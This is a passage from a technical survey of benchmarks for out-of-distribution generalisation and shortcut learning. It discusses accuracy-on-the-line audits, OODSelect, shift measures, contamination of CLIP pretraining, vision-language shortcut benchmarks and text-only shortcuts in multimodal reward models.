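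A harmful shift in the bias conflicts with accuracy on the line, the strong positive correlation between models' ID and OOD accuracy. Under such a shift, relying more on the shortcut raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy, which weakens the correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so they treat a strong positive correlation as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified.

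They then audited the main datasets for out-of-distribution generalisation, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. Other researchers' measurements suggest which datasets are affected. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.81 for PACS with sketches as the test domain and 0.89 for one test camera in Terra Incognita. FMoW is an even clearer case, with an R² of 0.984. These datasets fail the audit's criterion, whereas Camelyon17, which shows no precise line in Miller and colleagues' plots, does not fail it in the same way.

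Colored MNIST passes by construction if the test environment is the one with reversed colours. But ERM did much better in that environment after Salaudeen and Koyejo added a training domain with mostly reversed colours, so whether a test set is well specified depends on the training set.

Natural test data collected from a different place can still contain a harmful bias if the process that created the bias is the same there. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study in which a network learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Doctors at other hospitals treat the condition the same way, so X-rays from a new hospital may contain the same shortcut. The network could score well there and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

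Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise benchmark designers to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can change which patients come to hospital, why they have an X-ray and how doctors treat them. Correlations that depended on the old routine may then weaken or reverse. Designers would still have to check that the new data test the same task, because a new disease can also change what a diseased lung looks like.

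### Whether natural shifts are simply mild

This criterion could be circular. If every benchmark on which standard training does well counts as misspecified, no natural benchmark could show that shortcuts are mostly harmless. A benchmark on which the biased model performs best is a poor test of bias mitigation, but it may accurately represent the conditions developers face.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, provide evidence for this view. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. For each task, they compared models that used only features with a causal influence on the outcome to models that used all features. The models that used all features were more accurate on every task, both in and out of domain.

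These results show that non-causal correlations often remain useful when the domain changes naturally, but not that shortcuts are safe. A non-causal correlation can be stable, like the one between tides and the brightness of the night, so discarding all non-causal features also discards useful information. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) hold that results of this kind only appear to contradict the promises of causal modelling.

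The two positions apply to different questions. A developer who wants to estimate how a model will do in a typical new hospital needs a representative sample of hospitals, even if the bias hardly changes. Testing whether the model relies on chest tubes requires X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs and no tubes, however rare they are. Where a single failure is dangerous, this second test would still be needed even if harmful shifts were rare.

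### Why the slope can mislead

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy depends on which models the researcher plots. Suppose every model uses the background for a fifth of its decisions and shape for the rest. The background is right 90% of the time in distribution and 10% out of distribution, while accuracy from shape is t% in both settings, with t ranging from 60 to 90 across models. ID accuracy is then 18 + 0.8t and OOD accuracy is 2 + 0.8t. The points lie exactly on a rising line, yet every model is 16 points less accurate out of distribution because the shortcut reverses. A strong positive correlation therefore cannot rule out a harmful shift if the models differ more in general skill than in their reliance on the shortcut.

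A narrow choice of models can hide an inverse relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Damien Teney and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), used a more diverse selection of models and found that some natural datasets do not follow the usual positive trend. A study that keeps only the models with the highest ID accuracy is especially likely to miss this, because it discards models that avoid a shortcut and so have lower ID accuracy. Training-domain validation on Colored MNIST has the same effect, because it selects networks that use colour.

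Label noise can also reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST and tested them on data with a weaker colour bias and clean labels. When the training labels were noisy and the networks fitted them perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive when the training labels were clean, or when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised them. Sanyal and colleagues also found the inverse relation in experiments with noisy data on FMoW.

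The early-stopping result is a problem for any audit based on the slope, because the same training and test data pass or fail depending on how long the networks train. Noisy labels are common in crowdsourced and medical data, so an inverse slope there may partly reflect memorisation.

The lack of a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also does not prove that a bias has changed. Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, which does not change the relation between background and label. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. Camelyon17 may be similar, because the stain does not predict the label there. The wide scatter in accuracy on the test hospital may only reflect differences in how networks respond to an unfamiliar stain.

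The relation can also be a curve. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped pattern that appears when the data contain a spurious correlation. This affects a popular method that estimates OOD accuracy without labels from how often pairs of models agree. Agreement followed almost the same pattern as accuracy when there was no spurious correlation, but it was higher than accuracy when there was one, probably because two models that use the same shortcut agree even when both are wrong.

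Researchers can test for known failures instead of relying on the slope. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares the OOD scores of question-answering models with their reliance on shortcuts already documented in such models.

### Inverse patterns within a test set

A test set with a rising line overall can still contain many examples on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

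1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix the size of the subset, then use gradient descent to choose the examples that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the choice.

They count a correlation below −0.3 as an inverse pattern. The table gives the largest subset with such a correlation in each test set, with shares calculated from the counts:

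| Test set | Models | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one source collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
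| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The subset makes up more than half of the test set only for the chest X-rays, where models had to tell images with any abnormality from those without. The correlation was 0.86 for all patients and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. For the overall correlation to be positive, gains on the remaining 23% of patients must have been very steep. For example, if a better model gains one point overall but loses one point on the subset, it must gain almost eight points on the rest.

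In Terra Incognita, a subset of up to 1,000 photographs had a correlation of −0.77, compared with 0.89 for the full set. The subset included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats, while the other photographs tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the centre of the picture in daylight. This suggests that the better models had learned to depend on daylight or a clear view.

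### Whether the selection creates the pattern

OODSelect selects examples for an inverse correlation, so with enough examples and few models it would find some by chance. Testing on separate models is the main safeguard, because a chance pattern would mostly vanish with new models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also reached the same conclusion when they used different families of network for selection and evaluation, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although the strength of the correlation changed.

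In other controls, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the examples least like the training data, as measured with a pretrained image model, did not show the inverse pattern either. Rank correlations were similar to ordinary ones, so the results were not due to a few unusual models. Separate searches for subsets of different sizes found many of the same examples.

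Wrong labels are harder to exclude. If a clear picture of a bobcat is labelled "coyote", better models will be marked wrong more often, and the same will be true of new models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. But when almost every model gets an example wrong, there is little variation to correlate with anything, so this is weaker evidence against mislabelling than it seems.

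Their test of vision-language models, which had no training on the task, gives some indirect evidence against the possibility that most of the labels are wrong. If they were, the better vision-language models should have done worse too, but these models showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The result is consistent with networks learning a shortcut from their particular training data. It does not show that vision-language models are robust, since they may have seen some of these public datasets during pretraining, and the ID data are not really in-distribution for them.

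The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. For example, two models might be tested on 100 pictures. The model with the higher ID accuracy gets five fewer right in a group of 20, the same number in a group of 50, and 15 more in a group of 30. It is ahead by ten pictures overall, but behind by five on the first two groups combined. A search for the largest inverse subset would include all 70 pictures in those two groups, even though the model does worse only in the group of 20. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This is true of those patients as a group, but many of them may have been unaffected.

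An inverse subset also doesn't identify the shortcut. In the chest X-rays, 68% of patients in the subset were in a category called "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set, while the share with no abnormality barely changed. A simple change in label frequency is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the seven-point difference is only a modest clue to the shortcut. Attempts to describe the other subsets with language models gave inconsistent results. Running the same search on held-out ID data would help show how much of the pattern comes from the change of domain and how much from ordinary trade-offs between examples.

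Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the conference abstract they write that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the results better because the datasets differ so much. In PACS, even the best search found only 250 sketches, which supports the suspicion that this test set contains little harmful bias of the kind these models learn.

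### Measuring the shift directly

Two projects have tried to measure how the data differ, instead of inferring it from the models' scores. *OoD-Bench* gives formulas for the two kinds of shift it distinguishes, diversity shift and correlation shift. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and z a feature that does not define the task, such as the background:

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z that occur in only one dataset;

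correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values of z that occur in both.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and for continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. In the earlier example of ten animal pictures, pasture and sand each appear in 40% of the pictures and grey walls in 20%. Reversing the bias lowers the probability that a picture with pasture shows a cow from 0.75 to 0.25, and lowers the probability that a picture with sand shows a camel by the same amount. The correlation shift is 0.4 and the diversity shift is zero. If the test pictures also had brick walls instead of grey ones, the diversity shift would be 0.2.

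Real pictures don't come with a list of background features, so *OoD-Bench* estimates both quantities with a neural network. The network learns to tell training examples from test examples, using the picture and its label. This forces it to find features whose frequency or relation to the label differs between the two sets. A statistical estimate of how these features are distributed then gives the two measures. Most of the datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift:

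| Mainly diversity shift | Mainly correlation shift |
|---|---|
| PACS | Colored MNIST |
| Office-Home | NICO, photographs of objects in varied contexts |
| Terra Incognita | A modified version of CelebA |
| Camelyon17 | |

Three of the four datasets in the left column are from DomainBed and the fourth is from WILDS, which may explain why methods for removing unstable correlations gained so little on those benchmarks. In *OoD-Bench*'s comparison on these four datasets, ERM averaged 70.5% and IRM 70.3%, and only one of 15 specialised methods had a higher average than ERM. Most methods beat ERM on only one of the two kinds of dataset or on neither.

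However, a correlation shift is not necessarily harmful. *OoD-Bench* found a noticeable one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, even though their pictures look alike to people. Miller and colleagues still found an almost perfectly linear relationship between models' accuracies on the two datasets, with an R² of 0.996. The background model example suggests that both findings can be true because a bias can weaken without becoming a disadvantage.

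The formula also does not account for the direction of the change. If both backgrounds are equally common, the correlation shift is 0.1 whether bias strength falls from 90% to 80% or rises from 80% to 90%, although the rise would help a biased model. A rise from 60% to 95% gives 0.35, more than twice the 0.15 for a fall from 90% to 75%, the point at which the background model no longer does better. To test for bias, a benchmark designer therefore needs to know the direction of the shift and the reliability of the task signal as well as the size of the shift.

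*NICO++* (2023) uses a different pair of measures, covariate shift and concept shift, to compare nine image datasets, including PACS, VLCS, DomainNet, Office-Home, iWildCam and FMoW. The NICO++ dataset, which has 200,000 images, had the highest covariate shift and the lowest concept shift of the nine. Dong and colleagues credit *NICO++* with showing that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

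NICO++ presents low concept shift as an advantage, and for its purpose it probably is. If the same picture would get different labels in different domains, no model could be right in all of them, so a low score would partly reflect inconsistent labelling. High covariate shift makes the test demanding because the contexts are unfamiliar. But a test for dataset bias needs the relation between background and label to change while the meaning of the labels stays the same. A dataset designed to keep every relation to the label stable would be a good test of whether a model can recognise dogs in new places, but it would not be a good way to find out whether the model treats grass as evidence of a dog.

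## Tests of large pretrained models

The PACS sketches test generalisation in a network that has seen only photographs, paintings and cartoons. Models such as CLIP, however, first learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, many of them sketches. If such a model does well on the PACS sketches, it may have generalised from the training domains, or it may have learned to recognise sketches before fine-tuning, the further training on a particular task. Leaving a domain out of fine-tuning therefore no longer shows whether a model can generalise to it.

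*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of this leakage. In sample contamination, the pretraining data contain the test images or near copies of them. In domain contamination, they contain other images of the same kind. Earlier work had removed the near copies from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, compared with at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set.

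### CLIP trained without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the effect of domain contamination by removing the renditions and retraining CLIP from scratch. They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. After labelling 19,000 by hand, they trained classifiers to recognise natural images and renditions, and kept only pictures that the classifiers sorted with about 98% precision. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets.

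These are the accuracies of three CLIP models, each trained on 57 million pictures:

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions, while accuracy on natural pictures rose slightly. The drop was about the same at every training size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding more natural pictures did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained on one domain generalises about as poorly as networks trained on ImageNet.

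The model generalised a little, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Training sets with more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that CLIP's success on sketches comes largely from having seen sketches. It does not measure reliance on shortcuts, because a change of style is mainly a diversity shift and need not change how any background relates to the label.

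### A protocol with less leakage

Few research groups can retrain CLIP for every benchmark. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead propose changes to the DomainBed protocol, whose networks start from supervised pretraining on ImageNet, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They looked for leakage by comparing two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50. Training only the last layer relies heavily on the pretrained features, whereas training the whole network makes more use of the new data.

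On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training all layers gave 65.5%. On PACS, the two methods were nearly level when the test domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but training all layers was far better on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%). Training only the last layer generally worked best where the test pictures resembled ImageNet, which suggests that pretraining had supplied much of what the test required.

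This evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning can also damage features that are good for reasons unrelated to the test domain. Galstyan and colleagues got excellent results on hospital slides with frozen features learned from ordinary photographs. Those photographs included no slides, so leakage can't explain the results.

Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without class labels. They also recommend testing each model on several domains, because tuning one model to all of them is harder. In one group of domains from NICO++, choosing hyperparameters on the test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain and 0.72 points with three.

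They then reran ten methods on five datasets, using self-supervised pretraining throughout and two test domains at a time on the two largest datasets. The table gives average accuracy, with rank among the ten in brackets. SWAD averages a network's weights over many training steps, and RSC suppresses the most influential features during training.

| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
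|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |
| Group DRO | 67.6% (8) | 64.9% (10) | 71.3% (8) |
| IRM | 67.5% (9) | 65.5% (7) | 71.6% (7) |

Yu and colleagues take the changes in rank as a sign that the old protocol compares methods unfairly. SWAD leads consistently, but many of the other changes in rank mean little. With the vision transformer, eight of the ten methods are within 0.8 points of each other, so a difference of a few tenths of a point can move a method several places.

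With less leakage, IRM still trailed ERM on average, but the gap shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. The reduced leakage may have little to do with this. Two thirds of the old gap came from DomainNet, where Yu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps because the training loss had not settled after 5,000.

### What fine-tuning adds

DomainBed scores have risen considerably since researchers began initialising models from CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether this is because fine-tuning methods have improved or only because the pretrained features are better.

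Teterwak and colleagues separate test pictures by how well the pretrained model has already learned them, using an alignment score computed before any fine-tuning. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between a picture's vector and the vector for its correct label, as in "a photo of a dog". They discard pictures with scores below 0.15, where many labels are wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contains the written name of the object. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy starts to rise.

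They applied this to five DomainBed datasets. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, MPA averages weights during training, and CLIPood combines averaging with guidance from CLIP's text encoder:

| Model | Well-aligned pictures | Poorly aligned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
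| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Model trained on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Training CLIP with ERM worsened its performance on well-aligned pictures and did not improve it on poorly aligned ones. The better methods avoided much of this decline. CLIPood nearly matched the result in the last row of the table on well-aligned pictures, but did no better than a combination of two older methods on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalise.

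That conclusion is a little too strong. CLIPood is nine points better than untouched CLIP on the poorly aligned pictures, so it must have learned something useful from the training domains. Some of those pictures are also harder, since even the model trained on every domain drops by 15 points on them. Most of the remaining gap between that model and CLIPood comes from the wildlife camera pictures in Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on all domains scored 83.2%. Without that dataset, the average gap on poorly aligned pictures falls from 18.7 points to 7.6. The model trained on all domains had seen the test camera's scenery, so part of its advantage there may itself come from a shortcut.

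The study also found that a test picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly, which complicates the account of leakage. The alignment score was a much better predictor. Having similar pictures in the pretraining data is apparently not enough if the model failed to connect them with the right words.

In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make CLIP forget the domains in DomainNet. They trained the image encoder until a classifier could not distinguish the encoder's output for DomainNet pictures from its output for random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. However, average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, and the ordinary training that accompanied the forgetting caused only 1.4 points of this second drop. The resulting model is therefore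 generally weaker, as well as less familiar with sketches.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found that it did worse on datasets further from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76. Their distance measure combines how unfamiliar the pictures are with how unfamiliar the class names are. Picture unfamiliarity alone had a correlation of only −0.10, against −0.61 for the class names, so the result is weak evidence about visual domains.

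### New data from a familiar domain

Collecting test data after a model's release rules out sample contamination but not domain contamination, and it takes far fewer resources than retraining. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (September 2026), Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 13 forecasting methods on time series such as electricity load and exchange rates. Six were pretrained models, all released before 1 January 2026, and every value they had to predict came from after that date.

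The pretrained models clearly won on five of the seven groups of series. On electricity, Theta, a simple statistical method, ranked first, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from repeating past values. The largest advantage was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model, a version of Google's TimesFM, had an error 28% lower than the best classical method. Wikipedia visits up to 2023 make up most of TimesFM's training data.

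Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then compared TimesFM with Chronos, a family of models from Amazon, on the same series, so that the difficulty of the series could not explain the difference. In a ranking of the six pretrained models, TimesFM was on average 0.53 places ahead of Chronos on Wikipedia and 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. They call the effect modest and treat it as an association. It also explains little of the 28%, because Chronos-2's error was 26% lower than that of the best classical method on the same weekly series. Either Wikipedia traffic suits pretrained models in general, or Chronos was also trained on similar data.

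### Shortcuts collected from actual errors

Waterbirds and similar benchmarks create a bias in the training set and check whether a model learns it. Nobody can do this with a finished vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures and has already learned from much of the web. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore began with the mistakes of such a model and worked back to the shortcuts:

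1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then examined its own errors and proposed a shortcut for 1,717 of them. Human annotators accepted 194.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected shortcut and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. They kept the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the shortcut.

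The result, SpuriVerse, contains 124 shortcuts, each with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that include the shortcut. In one example from the paper, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is visible. In another, a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

The last step is a useful check, but ten pictures per set is a small sample. If a shortcut had no effect and a model was right half the time on both sets, chance would produce a gap of at least 30 percentage points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about a third of the time. Some of the 124 shortcuts may therefore not be real, although the human review makes this less likely.

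In the June 2025 preprint of *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, the best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the original questions correctly. The conference version averages scores over repeated runs, and its best score is 35.0%. Guessing would give 40.7%. Models score below guessing partly because every question is one that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and o4-mini did best on them with 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The models tested, which include o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

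Warning the models about shortcuts in the prompt helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained two open models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen shortcuts | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
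|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with shortcuts | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

They suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. The drops in performance on ordinary questions allow another explanation. The obvious answer is wrong in every question with a shortcut, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid obvious answers. Similarly, a classifier can score well on reversed Colored MNIST by predicting the opposite of the label that each colour indicated in training. The generated pictures without shortcuts would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had learned to ignore shortcuts should still do well on them.

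*Causal-HalBench* (2025) altered the context around objects in pictures and found nearly all the vision-language models it tested susceptible to spurious correlations. Newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL were sometimes more susceptible than older ones that scored lower on general benchmarks. The paper attributes this to larger training sets, but the models differ in many other ways.

Both benchmarks depend on a person or model proposing a particular shortcut. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) describes an automated search for associations that nobody anticipated. The method captions images in free-form text and uses a language model to turn the captions into candidate shortcuts, without group labels or manual inspection. Such a search could supply candidates for a benchmark like SpuriVerse, though each would still need a test of whether it causes errors.

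### Answering without the picture

The question itself can also contain a shortcut. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding, three of them medical or biological, and tested two of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the questions alone. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described an image that was not there and reasoned from the description.

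Guessing accounts for some of the accuracy that models keep without the pictures. On a test with four options per question, a model that normally scores 70% would keep 36% of its accuracy by answering at random. The rest must come from wording, general knowledge or familiarity with the benchmark. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of visual understanding, for much the same reason that the hypothesis-only classifier cast doubt on scores in natural language inference. However, the result does not show that the models ignore pictures when they have them.

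### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

A shortcut in a reward model can spread to AI systems trained with its scores. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge answers to questions about pictures. They trained one model on each of three datasets of human or AI preferences and tested each model on all three. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

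Removing the pictures from both training and testing lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the models had hardly needed them. For example, one of the three datasets, POVID, contains bad answers made by inserting false details into good ones, so a model can learn that descriptions unrelated to the question indicate a bad answer. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on that dataset and 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing. Answer length is another clue that does not transfer, since the better answer is the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID but 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, another of the three datasets.

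Li and colleagues correct for this by training a second reward model without the pictures. This model replaces the biased network in the weighting formula from Learning from Failure, so the full model learns most from pairs that cannot be judged from the text alone. The second model is biased because it lacks the pictures, so the method does not depend on networks learning the shortcut first.

The correction raised average accuracy across the six OOD combinations from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 91.4% to 90.2%. This is a much better tradeoff than IRM achieved on the hypothesis bias in SNLI. The method required no environment labels, but Li and colleagues had to know that the shortcuts were in the text. It could also give too much weight to wrongly labelled pairs, because a text-only model's predictions will often rightly differ from those labels.

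They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without selection. The score fell to 39.9 when the standard, biased reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the answers, and rose to 44.5 with the corrected reward model.
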